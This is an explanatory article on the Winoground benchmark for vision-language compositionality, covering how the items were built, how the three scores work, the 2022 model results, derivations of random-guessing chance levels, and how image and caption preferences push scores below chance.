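# Winoground and whether vision-language models can compose meaning: chance levels, scores and what they show

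## What is Winoground, and how did the first models do on it?

Winoground is a test for vision-language models, which are AI systems that process images and text together. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model passes an item by matching each caption with the right photograph. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test and reported results for twelve kinds of model, including OpenAI's CLIP. Crowdworkers got 85.5% of the items fully right. The best model got 14.5%, which is below the score expected from random guessing. Many researchers read the result as evidence that these models cannot compose meaning.

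### Same words, different scenes

The meaning of a phrase depends on its words and on how they combine, a property linguists call compositionality. One Winoground item pairs the captions "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug" with a photograph matching each. The captions contain the same seven words, and both photographs show a mug and some grass. A bag-of-words model, which registers the words or objects present but not the relations among them, can therefore only guess which caption matches which photograph.

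Let s(C, I) be the score a model gives to caption C paired with image I, where a higher score means a better match. If s depends on C only through the words it contains, then s(C₀, I) = s(C₁, I) for every image I, because C₀ and C₁ contain the same words. When the model has to pick a photograph for each caption, it therefore picks the same one both times, and one of the two picks must be wrong.

None of the models in the test is literally a bag of words. CLIP's text network, for example, receives the words in sequence and could in principle use their order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that such models do so in practice. The researchers gave BLIP, another vision-language model, a picture of a horse eating grass, and BLIP put 81% of its probability on "the grass is eating the horse". When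 they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search datasets, most models lost only a little accuracy. They argue that a model can usually do well at ordinary image search without using word order, so training on that task does little to teach it.

### Four ways to get an answer from a model

Winoground's scoring rules need the number s(C, I), and models produce it in different ways.

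CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a separate network turns the caption into a vector of the same length. The image and caption are compared only at the end, when they are scored by the cosine similarity of their vectors, a measure of how nearly the vectors point in the same direction. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the similarity of the true pairings in each batch and lowered the similarity of the roughly one billion wrong ones. Very few of the wrong captions will have had the same words as the right one, so a rough idea of what is in the picture would usually have been enough to pick out the right caption.

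A model with a matching head avoids that last limitation. The image and caption go through one network together, or through two networks whose later layers exchange information, and a small classifier on top scores how well they match. The model can therefore use the caption when interpreting the image. It is slower than a dual encoder, which can store its vectors and reuse them, because it has to process every pair afresh.

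Generative models take images and text and answer in text, so they have no built-in score for how well a caption matches an image. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) turn the caption into a question, such as "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?", and ask the model to answer yes or no. Their score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", which they call VQAScore (VQA stands for visual question answering). Because this score is continuous, it can be used directly under Winoground's rules.

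The remaining option is to force the model to choose an answer. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) introduced a version called WinogroundVQA, in which GPT-3.5 rewrites each caption as a question like "Is the mug in the grass?" and the model has to answer yes or no. This works even for models that expose no probabilities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead had the model pick between two captions for one image, where guessing gives 50%.

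Forcing a model to answer "yes" or "no" discards information. If it answers "yes" for both captions, the captions tie, even if it gave the right one a much higher probability. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open generative model, answered "yes" to 80% of the questions about Winoground pictures whose correct answer was "no". They also ran several scoring methods on their own model, CLIP-FlanT5. TIFA, which breaks a caption into simple questions and counts the right answers, got 16.0% of the items fully right, while VQAScore got 46.0%. TIFA also changes the questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scoring method, but a gap of thirty points is a good reason not to treat a Winoground score as a property of the model alone.

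In their 2022 study, Thrush and colleagues tested only dual encoders and models with matching heads. All the models were already one or the other except UniT, which they trained further on image-text matching so that it would produce a score.

### How four annotators built the items

Winoground takes its name and basic idea from *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, in which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test of the same name as an alternative to the Turing test. A typical item gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", followed by the question "What is too big?" Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Since the two sentences are otherwise identical, a program that relies on which words tend to occur together should do no better than guess. Winoground applies this paired design to images, but its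 two captions contain the same words in a different order.

Four annotators with long experience in vision-language research and computational linguistics made the items by hand. Thrush and colleagues had a licence from the photo agency Getty Images to distribute its pictures for research, and the annotators wrote captions and searched the Getty collection together, with encouragement to be as creative as possible. An item had to meet two conditions:

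- The annotator prefers the pairings (C₀, I₀) and (C₁, I₁) to the crossed pairings (C₁, I₀) and (C₀, I₁).
- The two captions have the same words or the same morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) in a different order.

The word "prefers" means that a caption can be true of the other photograph, as long as it describes that photograph less well than the matching caption does. The word "morphemes" allows pairs like "the uncaged bird has an opened cage door" and "the caged bird has an unopened cage door", where only the "un" moves. The captions avoid gendered words, and no swap depends on gender, race or ethnicity, because the annotators would have had to guess the identities of the people in the photographs.

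Winoground has 400 items with 800 captions and 800 photographs, which make 1,600 image-caption combinations, half of them right and half wrong. It is small for a machine-learning dataset because Thrush and colleagues put careful annotation ahead of size. To get access on Hugging Face, users have to share their contact details and agree to use the data only for research, according to the *Dataset Card for Winoground*.

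The annotators also tagged every item by the kind of swap. The 70 fine-grained tags fall into three groups: swaps of objects, swaps of relations (verbs, adjectives, prepositions and adverbs), and swaps that involve both. Three further tags describe the pictures and apply only to some items.

| Tag | Items | Example, with the swapped parts in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 141 | there is [a mug] in [some grass] |
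| Relation | 233 | a person [sits] and a dog [stands] |
| Both | 26 | it's a [truck] [fire] |
| Symbolic (the picture contains a drawing or other symbol) | 41 | there are [three] people and [two] windows |
| Series (both photographs come from one photo series) | 31 | the person with the ponytail [packs] stuff and other [buys] it |
| Pragmatics (the caption needs a non-literal or preferred reading) | 24 | the kid [with the magnifying glass] looks at them |

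The series items are the hardest visually, because the two photographs usually show the same people against a similar background in similar light. A separate tag records whether the captions have one main predicate, as in "water is in a bottle", or two, as in "left is blue and right is red". About three quarters have one main predicate.

Some items require more than attention to word order. For example, the caption "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes a zebra. Diwan and colleagues later re-tagged the items to account for such demands in *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022).

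### Three scores from four numbers

Each item has two captions and two images, so a model produces four numbers for it. Two belong to the right pairings, s(C₀, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁), and two to the wrong ones, s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₀, I₁). Thrush and colleagues define three scores by comparing them:

- The text score counts an item if the model picks the right caption for both images: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
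- The image score counts an item if the model picks the right image for both captions: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
- The group score counts an item if all four of these inequalities hold.

Each score is the percentage of the 400 items that meet its criterion. The inequalities are strict, so a tie counts as a failure.

The text and image scores use the same four numbers, but an item can pass one and fail the other. For example, a model might give the right pairings s(C₀, I₀) = 0.30 and s(C₁, I₁) = 0.25, and the wrong pairings s(C₁, I₀) = 0.28 and s(C₀, I₁) = 0.24. The item counts towards the text score because each image scores higher with its right caption, by 0.30 to 0.28 for I₀ and 0.25 to 0.24 for I₁. It fails the image score because, although C₀ scores higher with the right image, by 0.30 to 0.24, C₁ scores higher with the wrong one, by 0.28 to 0.25. It therefore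 also fails the group score, which requires both right pairings to score above both wrong pairings.

Thrush and colleagues added the group score because earlier work on Winograd schemas had found that grading twin sentences one at a time tends to overstate what a model can do. A model gets no credit for an item if it gets any of the four comparisons wrong. For a model that produces its four numbers at random, Thrush and colleagues give chance levels of 25% for the text score, 25% for the image score and 16.67% for the group score. The group figure comes from counting the possible orderings of four numbers.

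### The results in 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested 19 model configurations, covering ten kinds of transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) and two older recurrent models, some in several sizes or versions. The table shows a selection, with the best result on each score in bold.

| | Scoring method | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | share answering "yes" | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
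| Chance | | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| UNITER (large) | matching head | **38.00** | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| VinVL | matching head | 37.75 | 17.75 | **14.50** |
| ViLT | matching head | 34.75 | 14.00 | 9.25 |
| FLAVA | matching head | 32.25 | **20.50** | 14.25 |
| FLAVA | dual encoder | 25.25 | 13.50 | 9.00 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | dual encoder | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| VisualBERT | matching head | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

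Nine of the 19 configurations beat chance on the text score, but none did on the image or group score. The conference version by Thrush and colleagues has no FLAVA results, so its best image score is VinVL's 17.75.

The scores are noisy because Winoground has only 400 items. Thrush and colleagues split the items into four sets of 100, scored each set and computed 95% confidence intervals from the spread. Nine configurations beat chance on the text score, and for seven of them the whole interval lies above 25%, though CLIP's only just does, at 25.03 to 36.47. VinVL has the best group score in the study, but its interval of 6.65 to 22.35 includes the chance level of 16.67%, so the score is compatible with guessing. The same is true of FLAVA with its matching head. For the other 17 configurations, the whole interval lies below chance, which is harder to attribute to bad luck. A model that knew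 nothing about word order and guessed would not do that badly, so these scores point to some systematic bias in the models' scoring.

FLAVA's results are the closest to a controlled comparison of scoring methods. Its matching head beat its own dual-encoder score by seven points on both text and image and by about five on the group score. This fits the idea that letting the image and caption interact helps, although the intervals for the two versions overlap.

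One Winoground item has the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Every model got it wrong except the large version of ViLLA, which got it right by a margin of 0.00013.

The scores also vary a good deal by tag. CLIP did best on the 26 items that swap both objects and relations, where its text score of 80.77 was slightly above the crowdworkers' 76.92. Thrush and colleagues point out that these items have some of the shortest and least compositional captions in the dataset, such as "watching the present" and "presenting the watch". The words in that pair change part of speech and meaning, so a model may be able to tell the captions apart without representing any relation between objects. CLIP's group score was 1.85 on the items with two main predicates.

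The models did worst on the series items. Twelve of the 19 configurations, including CLIP, had a group score of zero, and most of the others got one item right. VinVL did best, with three. The percentages come in steps of 4.35 points, which implies 23 items, although the tag count is 31. The counts for the other two visual tags do not match the results either. On 23 items, a guesser should get about four right and would get none right only about 1.5% of the time.

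### How people did

Thrush and colleagues also recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to get a more conservative human baseline than the annotators' own judgement, which would be perfect by construction. The workers had to be English speakers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, and could make no more than one mistake on a ten-question trial.

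Each worker saw one image and one caption at a time and answered "Does the caption match the image?" with yes or no. The instructions told them to pay close attention to word order. At least ten workers judged each of the 1,600 combinations, and the share who answered "yes" served as s(C, I). Under the same scoring as the models, the workers got 89.50 on the text score, 88.50 on the image score and 85.50 on the group score.

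People did this well even though each worker saw only one image and one caption at a time, and so couldn't make the comparison between captions that defines a Winoground item. In the magnifying-glass item, one photograph shows a child looking at someone through a magnifying glass, and the other shows a child looking at someone while holding the glass at their side. All ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, which is reasonable because the child has a magnifying glass in each. That caption therefore got the maximum score of 1 for both images, so the other caption couldn't score higher on its own photograph. The item counts as wrong on every measure, even though the workers judged the second caption correctly.

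Across all the pragmatics items, the human group score was only 41.18. Thrush and colleagues guess, but did not test, that human scores would be substantially higher if people saw both images and both captions at once, or if many more people judged each pair. The guess is plausible, and higher human scores would widen the gap between people and models. But the models also had to score each pair in isolation, so a model given all four parts of an item together might do better too.

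### What Thrush and colleagues made of the scores

The Winoground paper concluded that the models' compositional reasoning fell "dramatically short" of what the researchers had hoped. It was more tentative about the cause, and considered the models' image processing, language processing and amount of training data.

Thrush and colleagues found that the better models did worse on longer captions. The correlation between caption length and group score was −0.22 for CLIP and −0.23 for FLAVA with its matching head, while for people it was +0.20. Items with two main predicates tend to have longer captions. People's group score rose from 82.53 on items with one predicate to 93.52 on items with two, while the large version of UNITER fell from 13.36 to 2.78. Thrush and colleagues suggest that weak language encoding may be responsible. They also plotted which regions of a picture ViLT linked to each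 word, and found that it highlighted a brown dog just as strongly for "white dog" as for "brown dog". A model that gives adjectives so little weight will struggle to tell apart captions that differ only in where the adjectives are placed.

Across most of the models, those trained on more images tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.84 for the text score and 0.75 for the group score. These figures leave out CLIP and FLAVA, which Thrush and colleagues treated as outliers because they had far more training data than the rest. CLIP was trained on 400 million captions and UNITER on fewer than 10 million, yet UNITER's large version scored higher than CLIP on all three measures. So more data of the same kind would probably not be enough, at least for a dual encoder. The type of architecture did not determine which models beat chance either, since Thrush and colleagues found above-chance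 text scores both among models that process image and text in one stream and among those that use two.

Thrush and colleagues also thought it might help to focus training on the most confusable wrong pairings, since Winoground tests whether models can tell near-identical pairs apart. The two recurrent models, VSE++ and VSRN, had been trained that way and still scored below chance on every measure. Thrush and colleagues suggested that other weaknesses in those models might explain this, and they still recommended training objectives that emphasise similar but wrong images.

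Their explanation for the zeros on the series items is that a model whose image network cannot tell two very similar photographs apart may fall back on a built-in bias towards one image or one caption, and choose it whatever it is paired with. A group score of zero does not establish this by itself, because one wrong comparison out of four is enough to lose an item. CLIP's image score of zero on the series items is somewhat better evidence, because it means CLIP never matched both captions in an item to the right photographs.

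## What would random guessing score?

The chance level is the expected score of a model that guesses at random under a given scoring rule. Thrush and colleagues' chance levels of 25%, 25% and 16.67% are correct for models that output a continuous score for each image-caption pair. The 16.67% figure is wrong for models that answer in words, though several papers have used it for them.

### Four random numbers

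Suppose a model ignores its input and draws its four scores independently from the same continuous distribution. The choice of distribution does not matter, because the metrics depend only on the order of the scores, and ties have probability zero. Let a = s(C₀, I₀) and b = s(C₁, I₁) be the scores of the right pairings, and c = s(C₁, I₀) and d = s(C₀, I₁) the scores of the wrong ones.

The text score requires a > c and b > d. Under random guessing, each comparison holds with probability 1/2, and the two are independent because they use different numbers, so the chance level is 1/4. The image score requires a > d and b > c, and its chance level is 1/4 for the same reason.

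The group score requires all four inequalities, so a and b must both exceed c and d. Four numbers can fall in 4! = 24 orders, all equally likely. To pass, the two right pairings must take the top two places and the two wrong ones the bottom two, with each pair in either order. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 passing orders out of 24, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.67%.

It is tempting to multiply four halves together and get 1/16. That would be correct if the four comparisons were independent, but they share numbers. If a > c and b > d, then a and b are probably on the high side, so a > d and b > c probably hold too. Six orders pass the text score:

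- a > b > c > d, a > b > d > c, b > a > c > d and b > a > d > c, which also pass the group score
- a > c > b > d and b > d > a > c, which do not

A guesser that passes the text score therefore passes the image score two times in three, so the probability of passing both is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. This is below 1/4 because the last two orders fail the image score. In a > c > b > d, for example, c exceeds b, so caption C₁ scores higher with the wrong photograph.

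These chance levels assume that the four scores come from one distribution. A model that scores one photograph higher whatever the caption breaks that assumption, and its expected group score is below 1/6.

### Larger groups

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) extends the calculation to items with k images and k captions, and shows that a guesser passes the group score with probability (k−1)!/(2k−1)!. The proof uses an integral, but a counting argument is shorter.

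If the k² scores are arranged in a square grid with the correct pairings on the diagonal, the group score requires each diagonal number to be the largest in its row and column.

1. The largest number in the grid must be on the diagonal. This has probability k/k² = 1/k.
2. The second largest must be on the diagonal too, because any number off the diagonal has to be smaller than two diagonal ones. This has probability (k−1)/(k²−1) = 1/(k+1).
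3. Two off-diagonal numbers share a row with one of these diagonal numbers and a column with the other. Both are now certain to be small enough, so they drop out. That leaves k²−4 numbers, of which k−2 are on the diagonal, and the largest of them is on the diagonal with probability 1/(k+2).
4. The same step repeats until the last diagonal number, which contributes 1/(2k−1).

The product is 1/[k(k+1)…(2k−1)], which equals (k−1)!/(2k−1)!. For k = 2 it is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. For k = 3 it is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/60, so a test with three images and three captions per item would have a chance level of 1.67%. Treating its twelve comparisons as independent would give 1/4096, which is far too low.

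### Models that have to choose an answer

Many tests of generative models ask four separate questions about each item: which caption fits the first image, which fits the second, which image fits the first caption, and which fits the second. Each random guess is independent and has a 1/2 chance of being right. The text and image scores each require two correct answers, so their chance level is still 1/4, but the group score requires all four, so its chance level is 1/16, or 6.25%.

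The difference arises because independent guesses can contradict each other, while comparisons among the same four scores must be consistent. Someone flipping coins can pick the right caption for both images and then the wrong image for both captions. A model that scores each image-caption pair would need a > c > b > d > a to do that, which is impossible. If it picks the right caption for both images, it must also pick the right image for at least one caption.

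*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024), a Winoground-style test in which the captions swap colour words, gives the correct chance level for each type of model. Group chance is 16.67% for models that score image-caption pairs, because their scores are effectively continuous, and 6.25% for generative models, because they make a binary choice. The paper also warns that the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. It shuffles the order of the options for the generative models, so a model that always answers "A" scores at chance. With a fixed order, that model would pick the same caption for both images and score zero.

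The chance level depends on the form of the output, not the type of model. A generative model has the 16.67% chance level if researchers score it with VQAScore, the probability the model gives to "Yes", because that score is continuous.

In another common format, the model sees one image and one caption at a time and answers yes or no to whether they match. An item counts only if all four answers are right, so guessing again scores 1/16. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses four such questions per item to test whether models confuse different views of a scene. It reports accuracy on single questions, on pairs and on all four together, for which guessing gives 50%, 25% and 6.25%. On the questions about confusing one view with another, DeepSeek-VL-7B got 50.28%, 20.14% and 0.93%. Its accuracy was about chance on single questions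 but far below chance on all four together.

If a model must answer two two-choice questions correctly to score a point, random guessing succeeds 1/4 of the time. MMVP, a test of visual details from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), applies this rule to pairs of images, with one question about each image.

In general, the chance level for a group of questions is the product of the chances of guessing each answer. Questions in *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous inputs for multimodal models, have varying numbers of options, so its random baseline for groups is the product of one over the number of options for each question, averaged over its 86 groups. Test designers can also lower the chance level by linking questions. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), changes such as grading two-choice questions in sets of five (a chance level of 1/32) cut the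 average guessing score from 22.47% to 2.89%.

### Ties

Winoground counts a tie as a failure. This hardly matters with continuous scores, but it lowers the chance level with coarse ones. Suppose a guesser answers "yes" or "no" at random for each image-caption pair. To pass the text score, it must answer "yes" to both correct pairs and "no" to both incorrect ones, which has a probability of 1/16. The image and group scores require the same four answers, so all three have a chance level of 6.25%.

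As a rating scale gets finer, its chance levels rise slowly toward those of continuous scores. If a guesser rates each pair from 1 to m, with every rating equally likely, two ratings tie with probability 1/m, so each comparison is right with probability (m−1)/(2m). The text score's chance level is the square of that, which is 16% for a five-point scale and 20.25% for a ten-point scale. For the group score, the higher of the two wrong ratings equals j with probability (2j−1)/m², and both right ratings exceed j with probability ((m−j)/m)². Summing the product over j gives 11.2% for a five-point scale and 13.65% for a ten-point scale, against 16.67% for continuous scores.

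Someone who has judged correctly can also lose points because of ties, as the crowdworkers did on the magnifying-glass item. Diwan and colleagues point out in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that the same can happen when a caption is not quite true of either image.

Near-ties are a practical problem for generative models. *DEPICT* (2026) describes a way to turn such a model's answers into a score for how well an image fits a caption. Letting the model reason before answering raised its Winoground group score by up to 5.5 points, partly because it rejected both captions for 7.4% of images instead of 18.5%. After two rejections, both scores are low and nearly equal, so comparing them is unreliable. On two other benchmarks, which rank many candidates by score, reasoning produced ties and did not improve the results.

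### How far luck can move a score

A guesser will rarely score exactly the chance level. If the chance level is p and the test has N items, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(p(1−p)/N). For Winoground's group score, this is √(1/6 × 5/6 / 400), or about 1.9 points. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the chance level, or between 13.0% and 20.3%.

| Test and rule | Items | Chance level | Standard error | Range for 95% of guessers |
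|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text or image score | 400 | 25.00 | 2.2 | 20.8 to 29.2 |
| Winoground, group score, continuous | 400 | 16.67 | 1.9 | 13.0 to 20.3 |
| Winoground, group score, forced choice | 400 | 6.25 | 1.2 | 3.9 to 8.6 |
| ColorSwap, group score, continuous | 300 | 16.67 | 2.2 | 12.4 to 20.9 |
| ColorSwap, group score, forced choice | 300 | 6.25 | 1.4 | 3.5 to 9.0 |
| MMVP, pair accuracy | 150 | 25.00 | 3.5 | 18.1 to 31.9 |
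| MMVP-VLM, pair accuracy | 135 | 25.00 | 3.7 | 17.7 to 32.3 |

VinVL's group score of 14.50, the best in the 2022 study, is within the range expected from random guessing. CLIP's 8.00 is more than four standard errors below chance, and random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 100,000 attempts. For a model that answered by forced choice, however, 8.00 would be consistent with guessing, because chance would be 6.25 and the range would extend to 8.6.

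On the group score, the confidence intervals of Thrush and colleagues give the same result as the range for guessers for all 19 configurations. On the text score, eight configurations lie above the range for guessers, but only seven have a confidence interval entirely above chance.

The chance level is less clear for MMVP-VLM, a version of MMVP for models like CLIP. *Eyes Wide Shut?* counts a pair as correct if the model matches both image-text combinations. If that means choosing the right image for each caption, the chance level is 25%, and five of the ten models in the study have averages that a guesser could get. Zhu and colleagues apply the full group score to the same 135 pairs, which lowers the chance level to 16.67% and a guesser's usual range to 10.4–23.0%. Scores for the nine visual patterns are much noisier because each pattern has only 15 pairs. At a 25% chance level, a guesser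 would usually get between one and seven of them right, so a score from 6.7% to 46.7% on a single pattern is weak evidence that a model is doing anything other than guessing.

Testing many models makes it more likely that one gets a high score by luck. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) calculates this for the Winograd Schema Challenge, using 273 two-way questions. One random classifier has a 4% chance of scoring above 55%, but with ten, there is a more than one in three chance that at least one does. Similarly, if 19 random guessers took Winoground, there would be a 38% chance that at least one scored above the top of the range in the table. A model that leads a long leaderboard by two or three points may have been lucky.

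### Correcting for chance

If a model can answer a fraction q of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected score is q + (1−q)p, where p is the chance level. Solving for q gives the chance-corrected score, which in percentages is 100 × (score − chance level) / (100 − chance level). Guessing gives 0, a perfect score gives 100, and a score below chance gives a negative number.

Correcting for chance reverses the order of CLIP and LLaVAR, an early generative model, on ColorSwap's group score. CLIP got 11.67 and its chance level is 16.67, so its corrected score is (11.67 − 16.67) / 83.33, or −6.0. LLaVAR got 8.33 and its chance level is 6.25, so its corrected score is (8.33 − 6.25) / 93.75, or +2.2. LLaVAR's score is still compatible with guessing.

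Correcting for guessing puts different tests on a common scale, but the corrected score shouldn't be taken literally as the share of items a model understands. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, whereas real models often have partial information about an item or a bias that makes them do worse than guessing.

### Papers that use the wrong chance level

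Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, gave GPT-4V Winoground items as forced choices. Its group score was 39.25 with a plain prompt and 58.75 when it described the image before answering. Their results table gives 16.67 as the group chance level for both GPT-4V and CLIP, but the correct level for GPT-4V is 6.25. Using 6.25 raises GPT-4V's chance-corrected scores from 27.1 and 50.5 to 35.2 and 56.0. The mistake understates GPT-4V's performance but doesn't affect the main finding, which compares prompts scored the same way.

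The same mistake matters more in *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024), which applies Winoground's design to 500 pairs of short videos. The generative models it tests answer "A" or "B", but it again gives the group chance level as 16.67. Zhang, Cai and Lee conclude that LLaVA-OneVision-72B, at 21.80, is the only open model with a group score better than chance. At the correct chance level of 6.25, guessers on 500 items would score between 4.1 and 8.4. Six open models score above that range, including Qwen2-VL-7B at 15.20 and MiniCPM-2.6 at 11.20, as do Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10.60 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 10.20.

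Zhang and colleagues' results support the lower figure for chance. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, Video-LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and MA-LMM all have group scores between 6.2 and 6.8, which is what coin-flipping would give. With chance corrected to the lower figure, the claim that most models are at or below chance on the group score no longer holds, but models are still far behind people, who got 90.00 while the best model got 35.00.

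*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes Winoground's group score as the average of the text and image scores. An average would have a chance level of 25% and give much higher scores. VinVL, for example, would get 27.75 instead of 14.50. The description may just be a mistake, but any group scores computed that way are not comparable with the others.

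Zhu and colleagues derive their chance levels correctly but then compare raw scores that have different chance levels. They compare GPT-4V's 58.75 from forced choices with GPT-4.1's 69.75 from VQAScore and its 91.38 under their group matching score, which random guessing would pass half the time. Corrected for chance, the scores are 56.0, 63.7 and 82.8. The order stays the same, but the gap between the first two shrinks from 11.0 points to 7.7, and the gap between the last two shrinks from 21.6 to 19.1.

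## How can a model score worse than random guessing?

The group chance level of 16.67% assumes that a model's four scores for an item are unrelated. Real scores are related because each photograph and each caption appears in two of the four pairings. If a model scores one photograph higher whatever the caption, it picks that photograph for both captions and always gets one of them wrong. It therefore does worse than random guessing, which has no such bias.

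### Preferences and the match effect

The four scores for an item split exactly into three kinds of quantity. Each image has an image preference (u₀ and u₁), which raises or lowers its score whatever the caption. Each caption has a caption preference (v₀ and v₁), which does the same whatever the image. The match effect m is what a right pairing gains, and a wrong pairing loses, on top of those preferences:

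- s(C₀, I₀) = u₀ + v₀ + m
- s(C₁, I₁) = u₁ + v₁ + m
- s(C₁, I₀) = u₀ + v₁ − m
- s(C₀, I₁) = u₁ + v₀ − m

The value of m is the total score of the right pairings minus the total score of the wrong ones, divided by four. The gap between the image preferences is the difference between the two images' average scores, and the gap between the caption preferences is calculated the same way from the captions' averages.

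The text score compares two captions for the same image, so the image preference cancels out. Image I₀ gets its right caption if v₀ + m > v₁ − m, which means 2m > v₁ − v₀. Image I₁ gets its right caption if 2m > v₀ − v₁. Both hold only if 2m exceeds the gap between the caption preferences, whichever caption is ahead. The image score works the same way with the roles exchanged:

- An item passes the text score if 2m > |v₀ − v₁|.
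- It passes the image score if 2m > |u₀ − u₁|.
- It passes the group score if 2m is larger than both gaps.

This follows by elementary algebra from Thrush and colleagues' definitions, and it holds for any four numbers. Anudeep and Poddar (2026) derive equivalent conditions in *Where Compositionality Hides*.

A pure bag-of-words model gives both captions the same score for any image, so v₀ = v₁ and m = 0. It fails all three conditions on every item and scores 0%, below the 16.67% chance level for the group score. If tiny random errors broke the ties, its text score would rise to about 25%. Its image and group scores would stay near zero, because the errors would be too small to outweigh the difference between the two images' scores.

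Here is an example with numbers typical of CLIP:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.295 |
| Image 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.275 | |

Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the item passes the text score. It fails the image score because image 0 scores higher than image 1 for both captions, by 0.30 to 0.25 and by 0.29 to 0.26. The correct pairing still has the higher total, 0.56 against 0.54, so the match effect is 0.02/4 = 0.005. Twice the match effect is 0.01, which is more than the caption gap of zero but less than the image gap of 0.04.

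### How far a preference can pull the scores down

If a guesser's four scores are independent draws from the same bell curve, then 2m and the two preference differences are independent and equally spread. The guesser therefore meets the three conditions at the usual chance rates.

Now suppose that a model still has no idea which pairing is right, so that m is as often negative as positive, but that its image gaps are wider. Assuming bell curves throughout, the expected scores are:

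| Spread of image gaps, relative to 2m | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same (a guesser) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 times | 25.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| 3 times | 25.0 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| 5 times | 25.0 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 25.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Many of the 2022 results look like this. ViLBERT scored 23.75 on text, 7.25 on image and 4.75 on group, which falls between the rows for three and five times. The ten configurations below chance on the text score all had image scores between 2.5 and 8. A model that can't tell which caption matches which image could produce such numbers if it also scores some images higher than others whatever the caption.

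### Signs of preferences in the results

All 19 configurations in 2022 had a lower image score than text score. When comparing figures across papers, note that *Why is Winoground Hard?* uses the two names the other way round. Thrush and colleagues left the reason open, suggesting that text encoders may be stronger or that text may have different biases. For dual encoders there is a simpler candidate. Their score is the dot product of an image vector and a caption vector, so, writing I and C for the vectors:

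- 4m = (I₀ − I₁) · (C₀ − C₁)
- image gap = (I₀ − I₁) · (C₀ + C₁)/2
- caption gap = (C₀ − C₁) · (I₀ + I₁)/2

Two captions with the same words tend to get similar vectors, which makes C₀ − C₁ short. That shrinks the match effect and the caption gap together but leaves the image gap unchanged, so the image score should fall much more than the text score.

If this is right, photographs from the same series should affect the scores differently. Their vectors are also similar, so I₀ − I₁ is short too. The match effect shrinks again, but this time the caption gap does not, so the text score should fall. CLIP's text score was 8.70 on the series items, against 30.75 overall, and 18 of the 19 configurations had a lower text score on those items than on the whole test. With only 23 items, each drop is noisy, but the direction is consistent. CLIP's image score of zero on the series items is weaker evidence,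 because a model that passes 10.5% of items would get none of 23 right about 8% of the time.

Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, found a more extreme image preference in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. To test how well it matched captions to photographs, they added noise to a photograph, had the model predict the noise given a caption, and treated a smaller error as a better match. The error depended almost entirely on how easy it was to remove the noise from the photograph. On Winoground the text score was 37.5, but the image score was 0.25, or one item in 400. On a test where the model chose between two images for a single caption, it scored about 50%, which is chance. A model that favours the same image for both captions is right for only one of them, so it scores at chance on single choices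 and almost zero on pairs. Favouring one caption has the same effect when the model has to choose a caption for each image. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, report that CLIP got 49.0% of single left/right choices right but only 1.9% of pairs.

Krojer and colleagues then subtracted the error the model makes on each photograph when it has no caption, which removes much of the image preference. The image score rose from 0.25 to 10.2. The text score can't change, because the same number is subtracted for both captions. Correcting for a caption preference changes the text score instead. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, removed the advantage that LLaVA-1.5 gives to likelier captions. Its text score rose from 36.3 to 44.3, while its image score stayed at 37.0.

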